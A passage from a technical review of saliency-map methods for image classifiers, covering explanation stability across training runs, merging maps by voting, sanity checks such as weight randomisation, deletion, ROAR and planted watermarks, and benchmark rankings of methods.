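| Published average | | 0.699 | 0.777 | 0.690 | 0.643 |
| Average with equal weights | | 0.736 | 0.768 | 0.723 | 0.609 |

Of the three networks, InceptionV3 has the highest average under LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 has the highest under Grad-CAM++. ResNet50V2 has the lowest under both, with 0.519 for LayerCAM and 0.383 for Grad-CAM++.

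Within individual classes, the ranking of the two networks reverses only for pneumonia. InceptionV3's lead in the published LayerCAM average comes entirely from tuberculosis, which makes up 4.2 per cent of the test images but has more than half the weight. If we leave out tuberculosis and keep the other weights in proportion, DenseNet201 leads by 0.791 to 0.779. Averaging within each class already stops common classes from dominating, as Elangovan and Ting intended, but their additional weights let the rarest class dominate. With equal weights, the reversal remains, although the LayerCAM gap shrinks from 0.078 to 0.032.

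The ranking of networks by stability depends more on the measure than on the saliency method. Elangovan and Ting also report the correlation between the early and late maps, and by that measure ResNet50V2 is the most stable network under both methods. InceptionV3's LayerCAM maps have the highest IoU in the study (0.777) but the lowest correlation (0.220). This could happen if both maps covered most of the image, since large areas overlap by chance. Two random areas that each cover 87 per cent of an image have an expected IoU of about 0.77.

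The experiment also reports only one training run per architecture. The very small p-values come from comparing many images, so they cannot show that a separately trained InceptionV3 would behave the same way. *When Fine-Tuning Changes the Evidence* (2026), by the same two researchers, reports a similar reversal, but it used the same three architectures and the same kind of five-class task.

The evidence suggests that a ranking of networks under one saliency method may not hold under another. In Woerl and colleagues' study of 30 networks per architecture, the order of ResNet18 and ResNet101 on Imagenette changed between input gradients and top-layer Grad-CAM.

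Even with the same network and saliency method, maps can be more stable on one dataset than on another. *Explanation Stability of Test-Time Adaptation in Computational Pathology* (2026) compared maps from before and after networks adapted to new tissue images. For two adaptation procedures, the stability score was about 0.91 on one dataset and 0.87 on a harder one with nine classes.

### Separating the network, the method and their interaction

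Elangovan and Ting's averages form a table with a row for each network and a column for each method. The table's variation consists of differences between the row averages, differences between the column averages, and a remainder called the interaction. The interaction is large when the effect of changing the method depends on the network.

Differences between networks account for 82 per cent of the variation in the six published averages, differences between methods for 13 per cent, and the interaction between network and method for 5 per cent. These figures do not support the title's claim that stability is not a property of the network. But the shares depend on which networks are in the table. Without ResNet50V2, the interaction accounts for 42 per cent, because the other two networks have similar averages.

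Re Depaolini and Hasson's correlations between retrained versions allow the same calculation for six networks, with Grad-CAM and LIME as the methods. Differences between networks account for about 44 per cent of the variation, differences between methods for 33 per cent, and the interaction between network and method for 22 per cent. These figures do concern retraining, but only the final section of each network was retrained.

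The same approach works for the maps themselves, with a row for each member of an ensemble. Let $R^{(m,s)}$ be the map of member $m$ from method $s$, $\bar R^{(m)}$ the average of that member's maps, $\bar R^{(s)}$ the average of that method's maps and $\bar R$ the average of all the maps. Then

$$R^{(m,s)}-\bar R = \underbrace{\big(\bar R^{(m)}-\bar R\big)}_{\text{member}}+\underbrace{\big(\bar R^{(s)}-\bar R\big)}_{\text{method}}+\underbrace{\big(R^{(m,s)}-\bar R^{(m)}-\bar R^{(s)}+\bar R\big)}_{\text{interaction}}.$$

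If every ensemble member has a map from every method, the squared lengths of the three parts, summed over the table, equal the total variation.

For example, suppose one member computes the saturated function $\min(1, x_1+\tfrac12x_2)$ and another computes $\min(1, \tfrac12x_1+x_2)$. Both output 1 for the image $(1,1)$, and their maps are:

| Member | Integrated Gradients | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|
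| First | (2/3, 1/3) | (1/2, 0) |
| Second | (1/3, 2/3) | (0, 1/2) |

The member part is 71 per cent of the variation, the method part is 26 per cent and the interaction is 3 per cent. The method part exists because the occlusion scores have a smaller total. If we first scale every map to add up to 1, the occlusion maps become $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The member part is then 80 per cent, the method part is 0 and the interaction is 20 per cent. The interaction is larger because occlusion makes the two members look more different than Integrated Gradients does.

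Any such analysis must therefore state how it scaled the maps. For a randomized method such as LIME, it also needs repeated runs on each member, because otherwise sampling noise would be mistaken for interaction.

A large member part means the maps depend on the training run regardless of method. A large method part means the methods differ in the same way for every member, for example because one always emphasises edges. A large interaction means the choice of method affects which members seem to disagree, so a deviation map from one method may not resemble one from another.

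### Repeated runs, retraining and methods in one study

In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (2023), Müller, Toborek and colleagues examined several of these sources together. They trained 100 networks on each of three tabular datasets and 20 networks on news articles, changing only the initial weights. They kept the networks whose accuracy was within 5 per cent of the best and explained them with input gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, KernelSHAP and LIME.

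To measure sampling noise, the methods that use random sampling were run ten times on the same network and input. KernelSHAP was extremely unstable with too few samples. On the news articles, the average distance between its repeated explanations fell from about 6.4 million with 100 samples to 1.7 with 150. Some networks needed up to twelve times as many samples or integration steps as others. The default sample sizes for KernelSHAP and LIME in a widely used software library were too small for many of the networks.

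Müller and colleagues next compared different networks using the same method, including only inputs for which both networks predicted the same class. The networks' predictions were nearly indistinguishable, but their top features generally differed a great deal.

Finally, they ranked the ten pairs of methods from most to least similar on each network. The average Kendall correlation between two networks' rankings was 0.63 to 0.67 for similarity based on top-k features, and 0.69 to 0.95 for similarity based on the Euclidean distance between scores. If disagreement depended only on the methods, these correlations would be 1, so the network also affected which methods disagreed most (an interaction between method and network).

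The true consistency of the rankings is probably lower, because these averages leave out every correlation that was not statistically significant. With ten pairs and no ties, that excludes any Kendall correlation below about 0.51 in absolute value. The higher figures for Euclidean distance may partly reflect the scale of the scores, since a method with much larger scores will be far from the others for every network.

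The study did not include images or convolutional networks. It compared explanations only when either the network or the method stayed the same, so it did not calculate how much each contributed to the total variation.

### Merging the maps of several methods

Averaging different methods' maps, or taking a vote among the methods, is a poor way to resolve their disagreement. In the first example, averaging the gradient, Integrated Gradients and occlusion scores gives about $(0.39, 0.11)$, which is not the answer to any of the questions that the three methods address. Averaging one method's maps over an ensemble is different, because the mean map can be an exact explanation of the averaged output.

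In *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations*, Xu, Anguita and colleagues (2026) tested whether merged saliency maps are better at finding the parts of an image that a network needs. They applied ten methods to ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 networks, divided each image into 14-by-14-pixel patches and ranked them by average score. They then masked the top 20.

Besides a simple average, they tried four voting rules. The Borda count gives a patch more points the higher a saliency method ranks it, and adds up the points across methods. Reciprocal rank fusion gives extra weight to the highest ranks. The Kemeny–Young rule finds the ranking that has the fewest pairwise disagreements with the methods' rankings, and the Schulze method also uses pairwise comparisons.

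The table shows results for ResNet-18 on ImageNet and on DermaMNIST, a set of skin images. Lower values are better, because masking important patches should disrupt the predictions. (The printed definitions describe the decrease in accuracy and the share of changed predictions, but the paper marks lower values as better, so the figures must be the accuracy and the share of predictions that remain.)

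| Map | ImageNet: accuracy | ImageNet: unchanged predictions | DermaMNIST: accuracy | DermaMNIST: unchanged predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single method | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Simple average | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Borda, all methods | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Borda, selected methods | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Reciprocal rank fusion, all methods | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
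| Reciprocal rank fusion, selected methods | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Schulze, all methods | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Schulze, selected methods | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Kemeny–Young, all methods | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Kemeny–Young, selected methods | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.57 |

The simple average was worse than the best single method on all four measures, and votes by all ten methods were often worse too. Votes by selected methods usually did better, but on ImageNet they left more predictions unchanged than the best single method did. A user may not know in advance which single method is best, so a vote could still help protect against choosing a poor one.

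The selection procedure assumes that the methods' rankings scatter around a true ranking $\pi^*$, with a probability that falls exponentially with distance:

$$P(\pi\mid\pi^*)\propto e^{-\gamma\, d(\pi,\pi^*)}.$$

Nobody knows the true ranking, so Xu and colleagues used the result of the vote instead and looked for a set of methods whose distances from it followed this pattern. This can detect methods that fit poorly with the rest, but not an error that most of the methods share, because the vote would contain the same error.

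Saliency methods are likely to share errors because many have similar formulas. Seven of the ten methods in the study multiply by the input or compare the image with a baseline. If all seven use black as the baseline, they will all assign little or no importance to black regions, and they could outweigh the other three when the maps are combined.

Xu and colleagues also trained networks on separate parts of the data to make the networks' explanations more independent, and found no meaningful difference in the results. But separate training data does not make the saliency methods' formulas independent.

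A simple calculation shows how much shared error limits the benefit of averaging. Suppose $s$ methods estimate the same quantity without a common bias. If their errors have variance $\sigma^2$ and any two errors have correlation $\rho$, the error of the average has variance

$$\sigma^2\Big(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{s}\Big).$$

With ten methods, averaging reduces the variance to $0.1\sigma^2$ if the errors are uncorrelated, but only to $0.55\sigma^2$ if their correlation is 0.5. At that correlation, adding more methods cannot reduce the variance below $0.5\sigma^2$. Averaging or voting therefore helps most when the methods estimate the same quantity and their errors differ.

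*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead makes agreement between methods part of the training objective. This changes the network, so it does not help explain a network already in use.

Earlier schemes gave some methods more weight than others. AGREE, a 2023 scheme that Elangovan and Ting mention, weights each map by confidence in the method that produced it. If the methods' errors are uncorrelated, the best weights are proportional to $1/\sigma_s^2$, where $\sigma_s^2$ is the error variance of method $s$. Estimating those variances requires testing each method against the network's behaviour. Agreement with the other methods is a poor substitute, because it gives the most weight to the largest group of similar methods.

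## How can one test whether a saliency map shows what a network uses?

No single test can settle whether a saliency map shows what a network uses, because "uses" has several meanings and nobody knows the correct map for an ordinary trained network. Some tests check whether the map changes when the network changes. Others alter the image and measure the effect on the network's output. Recent tests on convolutional networks still produce different rankings of saliency methods.

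### What "uses" can mean

Suppose a network outputs $\min(1, x_1+x_2)$ and both pixels of an image have the value 1. Because the sum is 2, the output stays at 1 if either pixel changes slightly or if one of them is set to 0 (black). Setting both to 0 lowers the output to 0. Either pixel is therefore sufficient for the output of 1, but neither is necessary, and both gradients are zero. Whether the network "uses" the first pixel depends on whether we mean that the pixel is sufficient, that it is necessary, or that its gradient is nonzero.

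A pixel can also affect the internal computation without affecting the output. Suppose a network takes two pixel values, $x_1$ and $x_2$. One hidden unit computes $x_1+x_2$, another computes $x_2$, and the network subtracts the second unit's value from the first's. The output is always $x_1$, although changing $x_2$ changes both units. Sundararajan and colleagues criticised LRP and DeepLIFT because the maps these methods produce can depend on such internal steps, but someone studying the internal steps would want that dependence.

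*What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski et al., 2026) treats sensitivity and sufficiency as separate questions. Its method, SEAMS, searches for a small mask that preserves the network's output when the rest of the image is replaced. In a picture of a basket of strawberries, the mask tends to cover only one or a few of them, because these are enough to keep the prediction. A map of local sensitivity marks all the strawberries, and both maps can be correct because they measure different things.

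### Randomising the weights or the labels

If a saliency map shows what a network has learned, it should change when the network loses what it learned. Adebayo and colleagues built two tests on this idea. In the weight test, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, both cumulatively from the output layer down to the input and one layer at a time, and recomputed the map. In the label test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it fitted more than 95 per cent of them. Such a network has memorised its training images and does no better than chance on new ones.

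They ran the weight test on an Inception v3 network trained on ImageNet and on smaller networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Input gradients and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, and from its product with Grad-CAM, did not change however many layers were randomized. In the label test, Guided Backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit. Integrated Gradients was harder to judge, because the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers were randomized, but the signs of the scores no longer matched those in the original map.

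A small network shows why outlines can survive. It slides one 3 by 3 filter $w$ over a grey image, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. If $a_{i,j}$ is 1 where the unit at position $(i,j)$ is active and 0 elsewhere, the gradient at a pixel away from the border is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{i,j}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\,w_{k,l}.$$

A pixel's score depends only on which of the nine nearby units are active. In a uniform area the same units are active around every pixel, so all the pixels have the same score. At an edge the pattern changes, and so does the score. Even a random filter can therefore produce a map that looks like a drawing of the object. An edge detector also produces such a map without using a network, and Adebayo and colleagues found that its output closely resembled some saliency maps.

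*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found a similar division. All the methods that left the backward pass unmodified, including DeepLIFT, produced different maps when the weights were randomized.

### What a pass or a failure proves

A method can pass the weight test without explaining anything about the network. For example, a program that used the network's weights only to seed a random-number generator would pass, because its map would change completely when the weights were randomised. Sarpong and Commey therefore call the tests necessary but not sufficient.

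Binder and colleagues proved that uncorrelated noise achieves very low structural similarity, so the weight randomisation test can even favour noise. They also compared it with a removal test, which replaces patches of the image with a blurred copy, guided by each method's map. Guided Backpropagation did worse than plain gradients and Integrated Gradients on the weight test, but on the removal test it and several versions of LRP did substantially better than those two methods.

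Failing the randomisation test is not conclusive either, because a correct map may change little if some layers keep their trained weights. Write the network as $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the lower part and $g$ the upper part. If $\phi$ does not respond to a pixel, the output cannot respond to it either, whatever $g$ is, so a correct map must give that pixel a low score before and after $g$ is randomised. Binder and colleagues randomised the layers above the twelfth in a VGG-16 network and found that grass and the surface of a lake stayed unimportant in the LRP maps. In a ResNet-34, shortcut connections carry signals around each block, and the logits before and after randomising a layer remained strongly correlated. A correct map should then change little as well.

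*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised only the last three layers of a VGG16. The maps from one method, SplitLRP, had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with its maps from before the randomisation. This does not show that SplitLRP's maps are independent of what the network learned, because the convolutional layers kept their trained weights. That explanation does not apply to Guided Backpropagation in the original study, where its maps stayed the same even when every layer was random.

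The choice of images may explain that failure. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an MNIST image contains nothing but the digit. A trained network and a random one could both have maps that highlight it, and the trained network's map would still be right. They therefore designed tasks in which the two maps ought to differ:

- They deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise which images were incomplete.
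- They added a rectangle or a circle to some digits, then trained one network to identify the added shape and another to name the digit.
- They placed two small ImageNet photographs together, only one of which determined the label.

On these tasks, the Guided Backpropagation maps of trained and random networks looked clearly different, and in the two tasks with several objects, the trained networks' maps highlighted the relevant one. Yona and Greenfeld show example maps but report no similarity scores. They conclude that the weight test gives no reason to prefer plain gradients to Guided Backpropagation.

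Training randomness also complicates the label test. The test compares two separately trained networks, whose maps would differ even if both had been trained on the correct labels. For ResNet18 on Imagenette, the typical cosine similarity between two such networks' gradient maps was only about 0.23. The test therefore needs a third network, trained on the correct labels with a different seed. A low similarity after shuffling the labels is evidence that the labels mattered only if it is lower than the similarity between the two networks trained on the correct labels.

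### Repaired and recent randomisation tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two fixes to the weight test. The first randomises the network from the input upwards and averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image to reduce the advantage of noisy methods. The largest gap in structural similarity between methods shrank only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 for VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 for ResNet-18.

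Their second repair drops the comparison of pixels. It sorts a map's scores into bins, computes the entropy $\xi$ of the resulting histogram, and measures how much the entropy rises when all the weights become random:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)},$$

where $e$ is the original map and $\hat e$ the map after randomisation. A higher value counts in favour of the method. Of ten methods, none was best on all four combinations of network and dataset. The histogram ignores position, however. The maps $(6,3,0,0)$ and $(0,0,6,3)$ have the same entropy, so a method whose highlight moved from the dog to the grass after randomisation would score zero, as if nothing had changed.

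Pixel-by-pixel comparison is still common, but its result can depend on the measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tested the built-in map of a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. After complete randomisation of the weights, the cosine similarity was still 0.963, which alone would suggest that the map ignores the weights, but the overlap of the top 10 per cent of patches was 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. The high cosine was almost guaranteed because the map was smooth and had no negative values. *Playing the network backward* leaves out structural similarity because of Binder and colleagues' criticism, but it ranks absolute values, which can hide changes of sign.

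Trędowicz and colleagues applied the weight test to SEAMS using 100 ImageNet images. The masks of the trained and fully randomised networks had a Pearson correlation of 0.278, a cosine similarity of 0.357 and an IoU of 0.042. SEAMS always starts its search from the same mask but alters the image at random at every step, so its masks would vary somewhat even if the weights stayed the same. Repeating the search on the same network changed the masks far less than randomising the weights did, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 and IoUs of 0.52 to 0.62.

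The low IoU is weaker evidence than it seems, because small masks overlap little even by chance. In another of the paper's experiments, the masks had average budgets of 1 to 11 per cent of the image, and two random masks that each cover 8 per cent have an expected IoU of 0.042. The correlation of 0.278 is also hard to interpret, because masks from two trained networks with different architectures, ViT-S/16 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, had correlations of 0.27 to 0.33. These figures come from separate experiments, but they suggest that a correlation this low could result from comparing a trained network either with one that has lost everything it learned or with a different, equally competent one.

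### Deletion and insertion

Randomisation tests can rule out a method but cannot show that a particular map is right. Deletion and insertion tests come closer, because they use the trained network itself. A deletion test removes pixels in the order in which the map ranks them, highest first, and records the class probability after each step. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores pixels in the same order. If $x_{(q)}$ is the image after a share $q$ of the pixels has been removed or restored, the result is the area under the curve (AUC),

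$$\mathrm{AUC} = \int_0^1 p_c\big(x_{(q)}\big)\,dq.$$

A low area is good for deletion and a high area is good for insertion.

The two tests detect different faults. Suppose an image has four regions: a dog's face, its legs and two patches of grass. One network outputs 1 if the face or the legs are visible, and another outputs 1 only if both are. A complete map ranks the face first and the legs second, while an incomplete map ranks the face first but the legs last.

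| Network | Map | Deletion AUC (lower is better) | Insertion AUC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face or legs | Complete | 0.375 | 0.875 |
| Face or legs | Incomplete | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Face and legs | Complete | 0.125 | 0.625 |
| Face and legs | Incomplete | 0.125 | 0.125 |

For the first network, the insertion test does not detect that the map omits the legs, because the face alone restores the output. For the second, the deletion test does not detect this omission, because removing the face alone lowers the output to 0.

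Papers also use the name "deletion" for opposite procedures. In one experiment, Trędowicz and colleagues removed the top-ranked pixels first, so a smaller area under the curve was better. In their main comparison with other methods, they removed the lowest-ranked pixels first, so a larger area was better.

The main objection is that the altered images are unlike anything in the training data. A photograph with thousands of grey pixels scattered across it may confuse a network whichever pixels are missing, so the probability can fall because the image is strange rather than because evidence was lost. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues cite 2024 work by Wang and Wang, who optimised the order of removal for the test score. The resulting orders changed the prediction as much as possible but did not reflect how the network behaves on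 real images.

One reply is to fill the gaps more realistically. ROAD, for example, replaces each missing pixel with a noisy estimate based on its neighbours. Trędowicz and colleagues tested the same maps for a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, with both constant-colour filling and ROAD. When they removed pixels gradually and filled the gaps with a constant colour, a mask-searching method called iGOS++ scored 59.3 and Integrated Gradients scored 54.0. When they kept only the top 10 per cent of pixels and filled the rest with ROAD, the order reversed, and iGOS++ scored 42.8 and Integrated Gradients 51.0. The two protocols differ in more than the filling, so the filling alone may not explain the reversal, but the results show how much a ranking can depend on details of the test.

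SEAMS came first in both comparisons, partly because its search optimises almost the same thing that the tests measure, which is whether the output stays much the same when other material replaces all but the selected pixels. The result shows that SEAMS finds pixels sufficient for the prediction, but not that gradient maps describe local sensitivity poorly.

### Removal with retraining

Another reply to the objection about strange images is to train the network on them. Hooker and co-authors proposed this in 2019 under the name ROAR, for "remove and retrain". Cai and colleagues describe the procedure:

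1. Compute a saliency map for every image in the training and test data.
2. Remove a fixed share of the highest-scored pixels from each image.
3. Train a new network on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

If the map identified the important pixels, accuracy should fall further than it does after random removal. Hooker and co-authors found that many popular methods did no better than random. Cai and colleagues (AAAI 2026) reproduced this result with three networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and STL10, another photograph dataset. After they removed 90 per cent of the pixels, input gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all did worse than random removal.

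The maps may still have been correct despite that result. ROAR measures whether the remaining pixels contain information about the label, which is a property of the data. Suppose two pixels always match and a network relies only on the first. A correct map gives the whole score to the first pixel. When ROAR removes that pixel, a new network can learn to use the second and be just as accurate, so the correct map would fail the test.

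Cai and colleagues identify another cause, which they call the sign issue. Removing the pixels with the highest scores first leaves those with the most negative scores until last. But these pixels often lie on the object, for example on a feature that two classes share. Suppose a patch of fur raises the logit for "dog" by 1 and the logit for "cat" by 2. In a network with only these classes, the patch lowers the probability of "dog", so it has a negative score in a map of that probability. The patch therefore remains in the altered image, and the new network can use it to recognise the animal.

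In one example with Integrated Gradients, removing pixels by the absolute value of their scores reduced accuracy to 6 per cent below the level for random removal, which supports this explanation. But this does not help with duplicated evidence, so Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the highest-scored pixels and remove the rest. A good map should then preserve accuracy. To save computation and stay closer to the original network, they also retrain only the final classification layer, using 10 per cent of the training images. This takes about a hundredth of the time of full retraining.

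The next table gives their combined score, which is the area between the accuracy curves for removing the least relevant pixels first and removing the most relevant pixels first. A random ranking would score about 0.

| Saliency method | Small network, MNIST | WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | EfficientNet-B0, STL10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 26.01 | −1.44 | −0.41 |
| SmoothGrad | 39.48 | 5.24 | 0.92 |
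| Integrated Gradients | 72.48 | 20.03 | 21.67 |

Cai and colleagues treat the fact that this order matches their theoretical expectations as evidence for the new test. That argument is partly circular, since a test is only needed if theory cannot settle which method is best. The test also fills removed pixels with the same baseline that Integrated Gradients uses. They argue that scores relative to a baseline only make sense with that baseline. This is reasonable, but it means the test measures what Integrated Gradients was designed to measure.

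The arrangement of the kept pixels can also leak information. If they trace the outline of a kite, a retrained layer may recognise the kite from that outline even if the original network did not rely on it. An edge detector might therefore do well. Cai and colleagues compared the methods with random rankings, which do not trace outlines, so including an edge detector would make the test stricter.

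### Planted evidence

Researchers can create a known correct answer by planting the evidence themselves. In Yona and Greenfeld's paired photographs, for example, only one photograph in each pair determines the label. Researchers can also build the answer into the network. If its first step multiplies the lower half of every image by zero, any nonzero score in that half is an error. Grad-CAM could make this error because each cell of its coarse map responds to a wide area of the image, so a cell over the lower half may respond to something in the upper half.

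Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, added a translucent watermark to some of their photographs of 4,800 cats and 4,800 dogs. In one version of the data, the watermark appeared on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats, so it helped to predict the label. In a second version it appeared on half of each, and in a third it did not appear. They trained 25 convolutional networks on each version, combining five random splits of the data with five sets of initial weights. The table shows how well the networks separated cats from dogs, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

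| Training data | Tested with informative watermark | Tested with uninformative watermark | Tested without watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative watermark | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Uninformative watermark | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| No watermark | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The first group of networks relied on the watermark, because their performance dropped when it stopped being informative. The second group performed almost equally well in all three tests. A saliency map that shows what a network relies on should therefore give the watermark more weight for the first group than for the second.

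Clark and colleagues divided the average absolute score within the watermark by the average over the whole image. For Integrated Gradients, a gradient-based version of SHAP, two versions of LRP and Deconvolution, this ratio was about 2 when the image had a watermark and about 1 when it did not. Whether the watermark had been informative during training explained only 2 to 3 per cent of the variation between the first two groups. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 61 to 70 per cent. An edge detector that used no network also scored the watermark highly.

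They then reversed the colour coding, so that 1 stood for black and 0 for white. The pictures and the networks' performance stayed essentially the same. But for the SHAP version and one version of LRP, the watermark scored lower than the same area without it, and the same happened for Integrated Gradients in the first two groups. These methods multiply by the pixel's value or its distance from a baseline, so a bright mark scores lower when bright pixels have values near zero.

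The experiment gives good reason to doubt that a highlighted watermark proves a network relies on it as evidence for the label, but it does not show that every such score is false. A network trained with an uninformative watermark may have to respond to it to cancel its effect on the animal beneath. The third group was trained without watermarks, and its performance fell from 0.898 to 0.847 when one appeared mainly on dogs, so the watermark did influence its output. This group also had the highest scores on the watermark. Clark and colleagues require important features to have a statistical connection with the label, while an auditor may also want to know about influences that have none.

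Taking absolute values may also have hidden a difference. In the first group, the watermark should count consistently towards "dog", and signed maps might show this even where the absolute scores are similar. The study also leaves out Grad-CAM, occlusion and plain gradients.

A method that succeeds with planted evidence may still fail on ordinary photographs. Planted objects and marks are usually distinct and sit in one place, and the network needs only one of them. Real evidence can be spread over fur, shape and background, with each part partly duplicating the others. Failure with planted evidence is therefore a better guide to how a method will perform on real images than success is. If a method cannot separate a useful watermark from a useless one in this simple setting, we have little reason to trust it to do the same with a faint shadow on an X-ray.

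### What a map cannot determine

Some questions have no answer in the map, however good the test. Take a network with one pixel that computes $f(x)=x$, and another that computes

$$g(x)=\begin{cases}\tfrac{11}{9}x & \text{if } x\le 0.9,\\[2pt] 2-x & \text{if } x>0.9.\end{cases}$$

Both $f$ and $g$ output 0 for a black pixel and 1 for $x=1$, so Integrated Gradients gives the pixel a score of 1 in both. But if the pixel becomes slightly brighter, the output of $f$ rises and the output of $g$ falls. Someone who sees only the score cannot tell which will happen, and always making the same prediction would be wrong for one of the two functions.

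Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved a general version in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for saliency methods that are complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. They showed that conclusions about a network's behaviour drawn from these methods' maps can be no better than random guessing. Their examples include how the output responds near an input and whether the network relies on a spurious feature.

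The theorem assumes that the class of possible networks is rich enough to contain functions such as $f$ and $g$, a condition that neural networks easily meet. It also assumes that the user knows nothing about the network except the map. It is a worst-case result, so it does not show that maps of trained networks are usually uninformative. But the fluctuating derivatives that motivated SmoothGrad show that trained networks do have sharp bends.

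Plain gradients are not complete, so the theorem does not cover them. In the example they give the correct result, 1 for $f$ and −1 for $g$. But they cannot show how blacking out a pixel affects the output, because two networks can have the same slope at $x=1$ and different outputs for a black pixel. Integrated Gradients can fail at this too. Cai and colleagues give the example of $(x_1-x_2)^2$ at $(1,1)$ with a black baseline, where the method gives both pixels a score of zero, although blacking out either one raises the output from 0 to 1.

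Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then querying the network directly. To find out whether a network would still output "dog" without the grass, one can replace the grass in several realistic ways and record the output each time. A saliency map is still useful for choosing which regions to replace first.

### Current rankings on convolutional networks

Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, published in 2026, compared eleven saliency methods on 5,000 ImageNet photographs and ten medical datasets. They ranked the methods by six measures and averaged the ranks. Two of the measures are deletion and insertion. Two more start from a blurred image, restore the highest-scored regions and record the network's confidence or whether its answer is correct. The fifth, infidelity, measures the gap between the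 change in output that a map $S$ predicts and the actual change:

$$\mathbb{E}_e\Big[\big(e^{\top}S - (f(x)-f(x-e))\big)^2\Big],$$

where $e$ is random noise. The sixth, sensitivity, is the largest change in the map when the image changes slightly.

The table compares their results for ResNet-50 with two other tests on convolutional networks. The medical column is recalculated from their group averages, with each dataset weighted equally. The last column gives Trędowicz and colleagues' results for a ConvNeXt-Small network on photographs of premature babies' retinas.

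| Saliency method | Average rank, ImageNet (lower is better) | Average rank, medical images (lower is better) | Cai and colleagues, ResNet50 on ImageNet (higher is better) | Removal of least relevant pixels first, retinas (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 2.67 | 5.67 | – | – |
| Occlusion | 4.00 | 5.30 | – | – |
| Guided Backpropagation | 4.50 | 5.80 | – | – |
| SmoothGrad | 4.50 | 4.59 | 9.58 | 62.79 |
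| Integrated Gradients | 5.50 | 5.87 | 21.50 | 61.44 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 6.00 | 6.25 | 30.07 | – |
| Input gradient | 8.50 | 4.57 | 2.84 | 58.58 |
| SEAMS | – | – | – | 65.89 |

Grad-CAM is best for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where the object is usually large and distinct. It does much worse on medical images, particularly CT scans. SmoothGrad has the best average over all eleven datasets, but only by a small margin. It ranks second to last for the vision transformer ViT-Base.

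Saliency methods rank differently from test to test. Integrated Gradients scores well above SmoothGrad in Cai and colleagues' test, but SmoothGrad has the better average rank in Kowsar and colleagues' results, and the two are close on the retinal images. Combining the two methods gives the best score in Cai and colleagues' test but a below-average score on the medical images. Guided Backpropagation failed the original weight test but ties for third place among the eleven methods on ImageNet. Plain gradients passed the weight test and do poorly in both ImageNet columns, but they have the best average on medical images.

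Some of this disagreement is reasonable, since the tests measure different kinds of use, but some probably comes from the measures themselves. Kowsar and colleagues rescaled every map to run from 0 to 1 before computing the scores. This removes the signs and the original scale, which are both needed to compute infidelity because it compares a predicted change in output with the real one. The rescaling may partly explain why the infidelity values were so similar across methods. Ranking the methods then turns tiny differences in infidelity into full ranks, and averaging the ranks gives these differences the same weight as large differences in insertion.

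Kowsar and colleagues attribute occlusion's sensitivity of exactly zero on ResNet-50 to the method's fixed pattern of windows. A fixed pattern removes sampling noise, but the scores should still change slightly whenever the network's outputs do. More importantly, a correct map has to change if a small change to the image makes the network rely on different pixels, so low sensitivity doesn't show that a map is correct.

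## Can dropout and other approximations replace retraining, and is their uncertainty meaningful?

Dropout and similar approximations cannot replace retraining for measuring how much a saliency map depends on the training run. They vary the weights around one trained solution, so they may never reach the solutions that other training runs would find. The size of this variation also depends on settings such as the dropout rate. The spread of the resulting maps shows how sensitive a map is to that variation, but only a comparison with retrained networks can show whether it also reflects the effect of retraining.

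### How the methods sample networks and what they cost

MC DropConnect works like MC dropout but sets random weights, not units, to zero on each pass through the network.

Flipout belongs to a family of methods called variational inference, which learns a distribution $q$ over the weights. Each weight has a mean and a standard deviation, so the network has about twice as many parameters. Training minimises

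$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q}\big[\log p(D\mid\theta)\big].$$

The first term keeps $q$ close to a prior distribution $p$ chosen in advance, and the second favours weights that fit the training data $D$. Flipout adds a way to use different weight samples for the images in a batch, which stabilises and speeds up training.

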